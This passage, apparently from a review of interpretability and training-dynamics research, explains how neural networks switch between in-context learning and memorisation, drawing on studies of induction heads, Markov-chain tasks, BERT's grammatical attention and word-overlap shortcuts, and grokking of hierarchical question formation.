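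**The shared parts.** Both errors push *b* and *c* towards 1. Progress on either strategy therefore makes the other easier to learn.

The constant μ makes the loss favor the hybrid over in-context learning. It is added to the error of in-context learning, so the first bracket can never fall below 0.1. Some loss therefore remains even when in-context learning is perfect, whereas a perfect hybrid leaves none.

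The last term models the competition by penalizing *a* and *d* for being large together, because the same first-layer heads cannot fully play both roles.

| Stage | *a* | *b* and *c* | *d* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing learned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.100 |
| In-context learning only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Both, partway through the shift | 0.65 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.041 |
| Hybrid only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
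| Both at full strength | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.100 |

The loss falls at every step from the first row to the fourth, as the network passes through a mixture of both strategies. The loss would rise again if the network kept both at full strength. In the simulation, in-context learning comes first because *a* is a list of 20 numbers and *d* is a list of 160, and the longer list takes longer to learn, which the table can't show.

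The researchers put the preference, the competition and the difference in speed into the model by hand, so its reproduction of the rise and fall of in-context learning is weak evidence that they chose the right ingredients. Stronger evidence is that the hybrid's loss in the simulation briefly got worse just as in-context learning was nearly complete, and the researchers found a similar setback when they went back to the transformer's own loss curves.

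Singh and colleagues also used the model to choose a change to the data. In the model, if μ is 0, perfect in-context learning brings the loss to 0, so the faster strategy prevails and persists. They reasoned that in-context learning is at a disadvantage because it must match two different drawings of a character, whereas the hybrid matches a drawing to a fixed label, so they made the labelled image identical to the query. In-context learning then persisted, and the flip score settled at 100%. The same change prevented any decline in in-context learning in a 12-layer network with MLPs, although fading in such networks is slow and the comparison network had not lost its in-context learning completely either.

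### Dismantled, or partly reused?

Kendiukhov's 2025 review describes the fading of in-context learning (ICL) as a replacement, in which a model with enough training will "dismantle the ICL circuit and replace it with the IWL circuit" (IWL stands for in-weights learning). That was a fair reading of the 2023 results, which came mainly from the networks' answers.

The 2025 experiments support only part of this account. In-context learning did disappear from the network's answers, and the first-layer heads stopped doing their part of it. But the second-layer induction heads remained and kept copying labels, and the strategy that took over still depended on the context. Both strategies also affected the answers for a long period.

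The evidence comes from a very small network, and the result depends on details of its design. In-context learning did not emerge in a two-layer network without MLPs when it used either of two other common ways of encoding a token's position. When the researchers added MLPs and used only 5 drawings of each character, in-context learning faded and then came back. This looks like the relapses that psychologists see in children, and it makes the final behavior of such a network hard to predict.

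### Relative speed without shared parts

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, attribute the balance between memorising labels and copying them from the context to how quickly each strategy forms. They trained a one-layer attention network followed by an MLP on lists of 100 random items, each labelled +1 or −1. The last item was always a copy of one in the list. The network memorised the labels when the training data contained far fewer than about 10,000 different items, and learned to copy from the context when it contained far more.

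An obvious explanation is that the MLP runs out of room to store labels. Nguyen and Reddy show that their MLP had enough capacity. In their account, attention and the MLP form separate circuits that add their logits:

probability of label +1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*z*_MLP + *z*_attention)))

The circuits affect each other only through the loss. Attention's learning speed is proportional to the probability the MLP gives to the wrong label. This probability is 50% before the MLP memorises anything. Once the MLP gives the correct label a logit of 4, the probability falls to 1.8%, and attention learns about 28 times more slowly. If the MLP finishes memorising early, little loss is left for attention to reduce, and in-context learning never forms.

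The time needed to memorise grew as the number of items to the power 0.7, so doubling the items multiplied it by about 1.6. The time needed to learn copying grew in proportion to the length of the list. From these two results, Nguyen and Reddy predicted that the number of items at the crossover would grow as the list length to the power 1.43, and they measured an exponent of 1.41. Near the crossover, nearly all of about 250 runs with different random starting weights either learned to copy early or never did.

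Nguyen and Reddy's explanation of fading also doesn't require the two mechanisms to share parts. Once attention answers nearly every query, memorising slows dramatically but doesn't stop. If *w* is the strength of attention's contribution to the logit, the loss that drives memorising is multiplied by e^(−*w*), about 1/150 when *w* is 5. As the MLP slowly learns the labels, attention becomes less necessary, and a penalty on attention's weights reduces *w* towards zero. Without this penalty, *w* keeps growing and in-context learning persists. That agrees with the experiment in which Singh and colleagues made the labelled image identical to the query, since Nguyen and Reddy's network also matches exact copies.

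The two accounts differ on whether the slower strategy helps the faster one or only hinders it. Nguyen and Reddy's one-layer network has no second attention layer to share, and memorising only slows in-context learning. In the two-layer network, the slower strategy also supplies a part that in-context learning uses. Reweighting can evidently happen with or without such reuse, and a curve of accuracy against training time would not distinguish the two cases.

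In-context learning also appears and then fades in other settings. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes a gradual switch from in-context to in-weights learning on a different classification task. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simplified model with a gate that selects one of two predictors, and derives conditions under which in-context learning emerges and later disappears.

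### Forgetting on purpose

Some in-context abilities fade in language models trained on ordinary text. Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, studied the MultiBERTs, public language models with saved checkpoints. They tested whether a simple classifier could tell nouns from adjectives using the models' internal activations on sentences such as "The dog is happy". A model can identify the part of speech from the word itself or from its position in the sentence.

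In one test, Anand and colleagues replaced the two words' embeddings with random values, so only position could help the classifier. Its accuracy rose sharply early in training but had dropped to chance by the end. They call the lost ability structural in-context learning, and also found it fading in Pythia-1.4B. In another test, they swapped the words, as in "The happy is dog". Over training, the models' activations came to reflect each word's usual type more than its position.

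Models that perform at chance on random values may still use context. The smaller networks that Anand and colleagues trained often still relied partly on position for familiar words after they had begun to fail on random ones. A network late in training may have an in-context mechanism that works only on inputs resembling trained embeddings.

Resetting all the embeddings every 1,000 steps preserved structural in-context learning but prevented the network from remembering anything useful about individual words. When the resets stopped partway through training, the network memorised common words and used context for rare or new ones, even on highly skewed data where ordinary training left it unable to handle rare words. So memorisation and in-context learning can coexist when each works better than the other on some inputs. Weight decay, which had preserved the other kind of in-context learning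 in 2023, did not preserve the structural kind.

### Larger models in 2026

Kapl and colleagues compared ordinary transformers with grown models, which begin with a few layers and duplicate some of them during training, and looped models, which apply the same layers several times. On the character task, an ordinary 12-layer model again learned from context early, then gradually lost some of this ability as it memorised. The grown and looped models kept more of their in-context learning but memorised less.

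They then trained language models at several sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. At the largest size, the grown and looped models improved more over the course of a text than the ordinary one did. On grade-school maths problems with eight worked examples in the prompt, the grown model's accuracy was about 7 percentage points higher than the ordinary model's. Switching off induction heads harmed the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one. Most of the grown model's strong induction heads descended from heads that were already strong before the layers were copied, so here too training reused an early mechanism. But these results concern how much a model relies on context, and do not show that an ordinary language model loses in-context learning with further training.

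Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower task, can quickly shift the balance between in-context and in-weights learning. *Contrast Matters* (2026) tracks this shift in models that see other examples in the prompt while they train on a target example. When those other examples were random, the in-context learning score fell fast while the in-weights learning score rose steadily. When they resembled the target, in-weights learning stayed lowest, but the models were more likely to copy labels from the prompt. The copying score comes from deliberately shuffled prompts unlike any in training, so it may exaggerate how often the models copy in normal use.

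In-context learning may consist of several abilities. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) uses a task that separates copying an item from the prompt from combining pieces of information in it, with training experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters. It finds that control shifts among competing cues in the prompt. The value that the question asks for begins to determine the scores of the possible answers before the correct answer wins, and suppressing copying changes the margin between those scores. In the invented network that compared two numbers, the better mechanism likewise grew for some time before it changed the answer. The study uses only one controlled task, and its training documents share that task's format, so it is not yet clear whether other in-context abilities develop in the same order.

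## Four strategies in a transformer trained on Markov chains

The networks that lost in-context learning mostly had two strategies, copying from the prompt and recalling from the weights. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) introduces a task that allows four. Each strategy has an exact formula, so researchers can compare the network's output with each strategy's prediction at every checkpoint.

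### The task

A Markov chain moves at random among a fixed set of states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Before each training run, Park and colleagues drew a set of 4 to 2,048 random chains with ten states each. At every training step, they picked chains from the set, generated new sequences of 512 states, and trained a two-layer transformer to predict each next state from the ones before it. The sequences were not labeled with the chain that produced them. To test whether a network had learned something general, the researchers gave it sequences from newly drawn chains.

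The four strategies differ in what they count and in how they use the counts. A single-state strategy counts how often each state has occurred in the context, while a pair strategy counts transitions between states, either from the current state only or from every state. A generalising strategy turns the counts directly into a prediction. A memorising strategy also uses the counts, but to work out which training chain probably produced the sequence, and then predicts with that chain's stored probabilities.

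With *C* states in all, the generalising formulas are:

Single-state: (times the state has occurred + 1) / (length of the sequence + *C*)

Pair: (times the state has followed the current one + 1) / (times any state has followed the current one + *C*)

The added 1 keeps a strategy from ruling out a state it has not seen yet. Both memorising strategies use the same formula, in which the first factor comes from single-state or pair counts:

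sum over training chains of (probability that this chain produced the sequence) × (this chain's probability of the next state)

Here is an invented example with three states, A, B and C, and two training chains. The clockwise chain moves from A to B, B to C and C to A with probability 80%, and makes every other move, including staying in the same state, with probability 10%. The anticlockwise chain does the same in the opposite direction. The sequence so far is A B C A B B C A.

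| Strategy | What the counts suggest | A next | B next | C next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-state generalising | A, B and C occurred 3, 3 and 2 times | 36% | 36% | 27% |
| Pair generalising | B followed A both times | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Single-state memorising | Both chains visit every state equally often, so they are equally likely | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Pair memorising | Six of the seven moves are clockwise, so the clockwise chain is about 260,000 times as likely | 10% | 80% | 10% |

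Pair memorising gives the best prediction if the sequence came from one of the two training chains. But if the sequence is A A A A A A and came from a new chain that tends to repeat its current state, pair generalising gives a 75% probability that the next state is A. Both memorising strategies give 10%, however long the run of As becomes, because neither stored chain often repeats a state.

Random chains differ in how often they visit each state, so single-state counts help to identify them, but slowly. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy calculate that with 128 training chains, pair memorising nears its best performance after about 100 states and single-state memorising after about 1,000. Pair generalising needs about 10,000 states to match pair memorising.

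### Expressing the output as a mixture

Park and colleagues describe a network's output as a weighted average of the four predictions:

network's prediction ≈ *w*₁ × (single-state generalising) + *w*₂ × (pair generalising) + *w*₃ × (single-state memorising) + *w*₄ × (pair memorising)

None of the weights can be negative, and they must add up to 1. The researchers choose the weights that bring the average closest to the network's predictions.

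If a network gave A, B and C probabilities of 15%, 70% and 15% in the example above, an equal mixture of the two pair strategies would fit exactly. A mixture with 64% on pair memorising and the rest spread over the other three strategies would fit exactly too, so one prediction can't determine the weights. Park and colleagues therefore fit the weights over many sequences, where the strategies' predictions differ in various ways. The fits were almost perfect in all their settings.

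With 64 training chains, the weight moved from single-state generalising to pair generalising, and after about 1,000 steps it slowly shifted to pair memorising. The researchers fitted these weights only on training chains, yet the weights predicted how the network's performance on new chains would improve and then decline. In a run with 128 chains and a different way of encoding position, the weights shifted between strategies while the loss on the training chains fell smoothly.

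These fits describe only the networks' output, so they can't show whether a network contains four separate mechanisms. Park and colleagues offer some preliminary evidence from inside the networks. They could reconstruct the training chains' probabilities from MLP neurons after a network had returned to pair memorising, but not while it was generalising from pairs.

### The two pair circuits

Gibson and colleagues traced a circuit for each strategy in two-layer transformers with one attention head and one MLP per layer. They ablated the connections between parts one at a time and kept those that most affected the predictions, then ablated all the others at once to check that the remaining circuit still predicted well.

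Pair generalising uses a statistical induction head. The induction circuit described earlier copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current item, while the statistical version averages over what followed all earlier occurrences. At the final A of A B C A B B C A, the second layer attends to the states that the first layer has recorded as following A, the Bs in the second and fifth positions. Averaging them gives an estimated probability of 1 that B follows A, which a later MLP can lower to allow for the small sample. In the trained network, the information for matching passes mainly through the first MLP, although an induction head doesn't need that step.

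Pair memorising starts in the same way, with each state attending to the one before it. The first MLP then turns each pair of neighbouring states into a code, and the second attention layer averages these codes over the whole sequence. Gibson and colleagues call the result a task vector:

task vector = average of code(previous state, current state) over the sequence

The second MLP combines the task vector with the current state to produce the probabilities of the next state. Gibson and colleagues call this circuit a task recognition head.

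The MLP's nonlinear step makes the average pair code differ between the clockwise and anticlockwise chains. The clockwise chain's typical pairs are AB, BC and CA, and the anticlockwise chain's are AC, CB and BA. Each state comes first once and second once in both lists, so if a pair's code were just the sum of a code for its first state and a code for its second, the average would be the same for both chains.

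To test the circuit, the researchers computed a task vector on a sequence from one chain and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another. The network then used the first chain's probabilities to predict the next state. In the three-state example, inserting an anticlockwise task vector at the final A would change the most likely next state from B to C. This is good evidence that the task vector carries the identity of the chain. In networks trained on 64 and 128 chains, the traced circuit alone reproduced the predictions poorly, so the list of connections is incomplete.

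When a network moves from pair generalising to pair memorising, its first layer keeps attending to the previous state, while its second layer changes from attending to a few matching positions to averaging over nearly all positions. In the network Singh and colleagues studied, the second layer kept its function and the first layer changed. Both networks seem to reuse half of the older circuit, though Gibson and colleagues infer this from attention patterns and traced circuits and did not swap layers between checkpoints.

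### Abrupt, gradual and slow changes

Every network began with single-state generalising. This takes very little learning, because an attention head averages evenly over the sequence by default, which gives the frequency of each state. The next strategy depended on the number of training chains.

| Training chains | Course of training after single-state generalising |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Single-state memorising, then a gradual change to pair memorising |
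| About 94 to 7,000 | An abrupt change to pair generalising, then a slow drift to pair memorising |
| More than about 7,000 | An abrupt change to pair generalising, which lasts |

In the abrupt change, the loss stays almost flat and then drops steeply to the level of pair generalising. The number of chains does not affect when the drop occurs.

The network's predictions shift gradually between the two memorising strategies, possibly through strategies that use some of the information in pairs. But the first layer's attention shifts abruptly to the previous state when the network starts to use pairs, so even here one part of the circuit changes faster than the predictions.

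The drift from generalising back to memorising is slower still, and a network can memorise some chains but not others. Gibson and colleagues compared the network's loss on each training chain with the loss of exact pair generalising. They counted a chain as memorised if the network's loss was lower by more than the random variation they saw in networks that only generalise. The share of memorised chains rose along an S-shaped curve during training. With more than about 256 chains, it levelled off before reaching 100%.

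### Why weak biases lead to a sudden drop

To explain the abrupt change, Gibson and colleagues simplified the transformer until two parameters, both starting at zero, determined most of its behavior. δ sets how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and β sets how strongly the second layer attends to states whose recorded predecessor matches the current state.

β and δ are each of little use alone, because the previous state must be recorded and the second layer must use that record. By a rough calculation, the improvement therefore depends on the product βδ, which is tiny when both numbers are small (0.0001 if both are 0.01). This calculation doesn't explain why β and δ would become positive together, since reversing both signs leaves the product unchanged.

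A more careful calculation adds two weak effects:

loss ≈ (loss of single-state generalising) − *c*_β × β − *c*_δ × δ

Both *c*_β and *c*_δ are small and positive, so training pushes both numbers upwards from the start.

The push on δ exists because a random chain returns slightly more often than chance to the state it was in two steps earlier. With ten states, the average chance of going to another state and straight back is 9 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 9%. The average chance of staying put twice is 2/110, or 1.8%, rather than 1%, because both steps use the same probability and the average of a square is larger than the square of the average. The total is 10.8% instead of 10%, so attending to the previous state helps a little even before the second layer uses it.

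The push on β comes from states that often follow the current one, because the history before such a state contains slightly more copies of the current state than usual. Even an untrained first layer averages over this history, so it gives the second layer a weak signal to match.

At first β and δ grow slowly and steadily, and the loss barely changes. The drop comes when softmax turns them into attention weights. For a sequence of 256 states, the simplified model gives the previous state this share of the first layer's attention:

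| δ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the previous state | 0.4% | 2.8% | 18% | 61% | 92% |

Equal steps in δ make almost no difference at first and a large difference later, and the benefit of each number rises as the other grows. The loss therefore drops abruptly, even though the circuit has been developing since the start of training.

Gibson and colleagues tested this by replacing the second-to-last state of each sequence with a random draw, which removes the tendency to return. As predicted, δ then grew with the square of training time instead of linearly, because it now depended on β growing first. The theory also predicts how the wait before the drop grows with sequence length. That prediction held in the simplified model and in a fuller network trained with plain gradient descent, but it failed in networks with rotary encoding, a common way of representing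 position that the original two-layer transformer also used. The evidence therefore supports the explanation of why the drop is sudden better than the formula for when it happens.

### The race at 94 chains

The boundary near 94 chains is sharp. Gibson and colleagues found it by checking whether a network's second layer ever developed the attention pattern of an induction head. They then trained 64 networks on 94 chains with different random seeds. Some formed an induction head early, and the others had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

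Their explanation is a race between the circuits for single-state memorising and pair generalising. They picture the network's prediction as a mixture of the predictions of two circuits, *a* and *b*:

prediction ≈ ϑ × (prediction of *a*) + (1 − ϑ) × (prediction of *b*)

The gate ϑ is a number between 0 and 1, and training changes it at a rate proportional to

(probability that *a* gives to the correct state) − (probability that *b* gives to it)

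Suppose ϑ is 0.5, and *a* assigns the correct state a probability of 40% while *b* assigns it 20%. The mixture assigns it 30%, and moving weight towards *a* raises this probability, so ϑ rises. Each circuit's learning signal is proportional to its weight in the mixture. Once ϑ reaches 0.9, the signal to *a* has nine times the weight of the signal to *b*, so *b* improves much more slowly. A small early lead can therefore determine the outcome, even if *b* would have been the better predictor after full training. Near the boundary, small differences between seeds determine which circuit gets that lead.

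The transformer has no explicit gate, and Gibson and colleagues offer the equation as an intuition. The stronger evidence comes from two interventions that changed the circuits' speeds:

- Cutting the learning signal for the first layer's attention to the previous state to a tenth slowed the induction head. The boundary moved up by a factor of about two.
- Giving the second MLP a code for the true chain sped up memorising. The boundary moved up by a factor of about ten.

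Each intervention had little effect on how fast the other circuit was learned. Slowing the induction head is the cleaner test, because it changes only how fast the network learns. A code for the true chain also gives the network information it would otherwise have to extract from the sequence, which makes memorising easier as well as faster.

The loss of exact single-state memorising rises with the number of chains, and beyond a certain number it exceeds that of pair generalising. This is another possible explanation for the boundary, but it doesn't explain why slowing the induction head moved the boundary, since that does not change the loss either exact strategy can achieve.

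### The limit near 7,000 chains

Past the first boundary, a network that has learned to generalise from pairs can still lower its loss by memorising. Gibson and colleagues measured the time from the abrupt drop until the loss fell below what pair generalising can achieve, which requires some memorising. This delay grew roughly as

1 / (7,000 − number of chains)²

so by the formula alone, a network trained on 6,000 chains would wait 36 times as long as one trained on 1,000. At 7,000 the wait becomes infinite. The researchers obtained this figure by fitting a curve, since a network that has not memorised yet might still do so with more training. A separate estimate, from the falling share of chains that networks memorise, put the limit at about 5,000.

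They attribute the limit to storage. In a small model containing only the task recognition circuit, adding a layer to the MLP that codes the pairs barely changed the limit, but removing a hidden layer from the MLP that retrieves the probabilities cut it to about a tenth. Recognising a chain seems easier than storing its probabilities and looking them up. Varma and colleagues explain the critical dataset size in grokking differently, by the weight norm that memorising requires.

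The same small model cannot form an induction head, but it matched the pair-generalising strategy on new chains when it had enough training chains and a task vector of at least about 100 numbers, which can hold all the probabilities of a ten-state chain. Two different circuits can therefore carry out the same strategy, and one circuit can either memorise or generalise depending on the data. A mixture fitted to the output would not show which circuit produced it.

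### Trading accuracy against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the mixture using rational analysis rather than circuits. Rational analysis, an approach from cognitive science, treats behaviour as the best response to a task given the learner's limits. The paper's three tasks do not use Markov chains. In the simplest, a network sees balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns and predicts the next ball, so only single-item counts matter. The other two are regression and classification.

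In their model, the network's output is a weighted average of a memorising and a generalising strategy. If *p* is the weight on memorising, then

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = γ × *N*^(1−α) × (loss advantage of memorising) − (complexity gap)

where *N* is the number of training steps. The loss advantage is how much lower the loss of memorising is on the training tasks. The complexity gap measures how much more complicated memorising is, since it has to store every task. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate complexity by compressing the code and data for each strategy and taking the smallest file. They fit three numbers to the network's predictions: γ, α and a further number, β, that sets how heavily complexity counts (it has nothing to do with the β in the induction head).

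The table uses invented values: α = 0.5, γ times the loss advantage = 0.1, and a complexity gap of 10.

| Training steps | Evidence for memorising | Complexity gap | Weight on memorising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 5 | 10 | 0.7% |
| 6,400 | 8 | 10 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 14,400 | 12 | 10 | 88% |
| 22,500 | 15 | 10 | 99.3% |

Early in training, the complexity gap dominates and the network generalises, although memorising would give a lower loss. As evidence accumulates, the weight shifts smoothly to memorising. Doubling the complexity gap in this example moves the halfway point from 10,000 steps to 40,000. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore predicted that the time before memorising takes over would grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks, and their urn networks mostly followed the predicted curve.

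With only three fitted numbers, the model predicted the networks' behaviour well. Over 72 combinations of task and network settings, its predictions had an average *R*² of 0.97 in regression and a rank correlation of 0.97 on the urns, and they agreed with the network's answers 92% of the time in classification. Networks with wider MLPs behaved as if complexity counted for less, and memorised more. Park and colleagues had seen a similar effect on Markov chains, where a network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before pair generalising appeared.

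Under both the race and the rational account, generalising can come first and give way to memorising. In the rational formula, the mixture depends only on training time, loss and complexity, so networks trained on the same data for the same time should have nearly the same mixture, even if they start from different random weights. In a race, such networks should split into two groups when they are close to the boundary, as they did at 94 chains.

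The accounts also differ about learning speed. Slowing one circuit changes neither the loss nor the complexity of its strategy, so the rational formula predicts no change in the boundary unless a researcher refits its three numbers. Yet the boundary doubled when one circuit was slowed. This counts against using the formula for the early split between memorising and generalising, but less against the account as a whole, because Wurgaft and colleagues apply it only after an initial stretch of training. The formula seems better suited to the slow drift, when the network can already carry out both strategies, than to a period when one circuit has yet to form.

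The rational formula predicts that, with enough training, memorising will take over if it has any advantage in loss, although this could take extremely long if the advantage is small. Wurgaft and colleagues found that even networks trained on many tasks moved slowly towards memorising. If storage sets the limit, as Gibson and colleagues suggest, a network trained on more than about 7,000 chains will never switch to memorising. The two predictions are hard to tell apart in practice, because a network that has not yet memorised looks the same as one that never will. Enlarging only the MLP that retrieves the probabilities would help distinguish them, since the storage account predicts that this should raise the limit.

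## Shallow cues and grammatical structure in language models

In the Markov-chain task, researchers could write each strategy as an exact formula. This is rarely possible for ordinary language, but a shallow cue and a grammatical rule often give the same answer on most training sentences, and researchers can build test sentences where the two give different answers.

### Sentences that separate the cue from the rule

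One common task is to decide whether one sentence implies another. A network can do well on the standard data by checking whether they share most of their words. The HANS test set includes pairs on which this shortcut fails.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Word overlap suggests | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor advised the president. | The president advised the doctor. | It follows | It does not follow |
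| If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The actor ran. | It follows | It does not follow |
| The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted. | The tourists shouted. | It follows | It does not follow |

The same cue misleads a network that has to spot paraphrases. "How is Perth better than Melbourne?" and "How is Melbourne better than Perth?" contain the same words but are different questions.

Another task is to turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, moves the main verb's auxiliary. In this example, both rules move "does".

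The two rules turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into different questions. The linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", and the hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A network that always follows the linear rule scores 0% on such sentences, so a low score can show that a network has learned the wrong rule and isn't guessing.

### Attention to grammatical relations

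To apply grammatical rules, a network has to identify which words belong together. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied how BERT, a transformer trained to fill in hidden words in a text, learns to do this. In "The bird builds ugly nests", "ugly" depends grammatically on "nests", and "nests" depends on "builds". Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in a single type of grammatical relation. For each type, the researchers found the head that most often linked a word to the one it depends on, then measured how many of these links the heads got right overall.

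In all three training runs, this score rose abruptly during a steep drop in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Grammatical ability, measured with BLiMP, rose soon afterwards. BLiMP is a set of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself", where the model should assign the first a higher probability. Both rises were still abrupt on measures without a threshold.

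The order of events suggests that grammatical attention leads to grammatical ability, but it doesn't prove it. In fact, among 25 public BERT models trained from different random starting weights, those with higher attention scores were no better at grammar. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the training itself by adding a term to the loss:

loss = (loss on the hidden words) + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

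The second term uses the highest attention weight that any head gives each related pair. A positive λ suppresses grammatical attention and a negative one promotes it. The table gives averages over three runs. Guessing on BLiMP scores 50%.

| Grammatical attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 steps | BLiMP at 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
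| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Suppressing grammatical attention throughout training worsened both the loss and the model's grammatical ability. Promoting it throughout hardly changed grammatical ability and made the loss much worse. Brief suppression gave a small but statistically significant improvement in loss at 100,000 steps, but the improvement was gone by 300,000 steps.

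The suppressed model also showed signs of a different strategy. Its loss began to fall sharply at about 6,000 steps, earlier than in ordinary training, and for a while it was lower than the ordinary model's. The suppressed model first improved at using long stretches of context, and its attention was less concentrated on nearby words. Chen and colleagues conclude that grammatical attention competes with a strategy based on the wider context.

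The effect of the suppression depended on when the researchers lifted the penalty. Lifting it after 3,000 steps made grammatical attention appear sooner and rise further than usual. Lifting it during the suppressed model's own early drop in loss gave worse results on every measure than lifting it earlier or later. After longer suppression, the sharp rise in grammatical attention never happened.

This is evidence that one strategy can block another, but only in models trained under a penalty. In ordinary training, predictions from short and long contexts improved at about the same time, although the checkpoints may have been too far apart to show which came first. The penalty probably also discourages attention to nearby words in general, because grammatically related words are often close together. The researchers accept that the loss of grammatical ability may be caused by something closely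 associated with the attention they measured, rather than by that attention itself.

### The heuristic core

*The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) examines how a pretrained BERT model learns to generalize beyond the word-overlap shortcut. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. Its accuracy levelled off early on ordinary pairs but rose much later on the HANS pairs, as in grokking.

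One possible explanation is that separate subnetworks compete and the better one wins, as Merrill and colleagues found on sparse parity. If so, the subnetworks should have few parts in common, and the network should need fewer parts once it generalises, because a small general circuit would have replaced a large one.

To test these predictions, Bhaskar and colleagues pruned the finished model. They searched for a subset of its attention heads and MLP layers that could reproduce the full model's predictions, and replaced every other part's output with its average. They repeated the search 12 times with different random seeds, removing about half the parts each time.

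The subnetworks all scored within 3 percentage points of the full model on ordinary pairs, but they differed on HANS. One rejected 41% of the swapped pairs, such as the one about the doctor and the president, but only 18% of the "if" pairs. Another rejected 20% of the swapped pairs and 50% of the "if" pairs. When the researchers removed about 70% of the parts, the subnetworks still got 74–76% of ordinary pairs right but failed nearly all the HANS pairs, as a network that used only word overlap would.

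The same nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, including those that behaved like the pure shortcut. Twelve random subnetworks of the smaller size would almost never share even one head. The nine heads were also present in the subnetworks pruned from the checkpoint just before the model began to generalise. Four of the nine heads attend between words that occur in both sentences, which a network needs to do to detect word overlap. Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine heads the heuristic core.

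The second prediction failed too. At each checkpoint, the researchers looked for the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy was within 3 points of the full model's. On ordinary pairs, the subnetwork's size barely changed during training, but on HANS it grew sharply as the model generalised. The model was adding heads rather than switching to a smaller circuit.

If the shallow heads competed with the better rule, removing them should improve accuracy on HANS. The table shows the full model's accuracy with particular heads switched off.

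| Heads switched off | Ordinary pairs | Swapped pairs | "If" pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 33.0% |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% | 33.5% |
| Head 0 in layer 4 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 21.2% |
| Three core heads together | 80.4% | 3.6% | 20.1% |

Removing three of the heads behind the shortcut barely changed ordinary accuracy but nearly destroyed the model's ability to handle swapped pairs. The added heads therefore seem to depend on the shallow ones, since a network must match each word with its other occurrence before it can detect that the doctor and the president have changed places. There was also some competition between heads, as switching off one core head in layer 10 raised accuracy on the "if" pairs from 33% to 41%.

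The early heads remain, and the model still depends on them. The better rule cannot produce its answers without the parts behind the shortcut, so it neither replaces the shortcut nor simply competes with it. This is more like how a child learns to add by counting on from the larger number, using the counting she already knew. The second-layer heads in the in-context learning experiments were reused in much the same way.

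It is less clear whether the shortcut itself survives in the full model. Pruning can recover a subnetwork that behaves like the shortcut, but that subnetwork may be a combination of parts that never determines an answer in the full model. The full model accepts about two-thirds of the "if" pairs, so some of its answers still follow the cue. Bhaskar and colleagues found similar results in two other models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and caution that models with 7 billion parameters or more might generalise differently.

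### Unstable rules for forming questions

*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported that transformers strongly prefer the linear rule for questions, and suggested that large models succeed at grammar because of their huge training sets. But in 2023 Murty and colleagues found that small transformers do move to the hierarchical rule if training continues long after they have mastered the training sentences, a phenomenon they called structural grokking.

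Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) showed in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* that the training objective is part of the reason. They compared five objectives on five grammatical tasks, and only ordinary language modelling, in which the network predicts every word, consistently led to the hierarchical rule. One of the other objectives was to predict only the output, such as the question. Having to predict the original statement as well favours learning how sentences are built.

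They then pruned attention heads at different points in training to look for subnetworks that followed the linear rule or the hierarchical rule. Both kinds coexisted throughout training, even when the whole network's answers were closer to one rule than the other. This fits the overlapping-waves picture better than the answers alone do.

The training sentences also matter. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers on questions that fit both rules and on a second task, copying statements. Some statements had a clause in the middle (centre embedding), as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". To predict "does" after "sing", the network has to keep track of the unicorn across the clause. Other statements had the clause at the end, so the nearest noun is enough to predict the verb.

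All the networks reached 100% on ordinary test questions. But none of the 50 runs without centre-embedded statements to copy learned the hierarchical rule, while most runs learned it when all the copied statements had centre embedding. The copying task never showed the networks how to form a question from such a statement, so they must have carried the grammatical structure over from copying to question formation.

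When trained on a mixture of statements, many networks did not settle on either rule. Qin and colleagues tested each network every 2,000 steps on sentences that separate the rules, and measured instability as the average absolute change in accuracy between consecutive tests. A network that scored 90%, 20%, 80% and 30% would have an average change of 60 points. In some runs this accuracy swung widely while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed perfect. The stable runs all ended at either 0% or 100%, and the less stable a run was, the less consistently it applied one rule.

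The variety of centre-embedded statements determined whether the networks settled on a rule at all. The researchers measured this variety by counting the different sentence structures in the copying data, ignoring vocabulary.

| Number of sentence structures | What happened in training |
|---|---|
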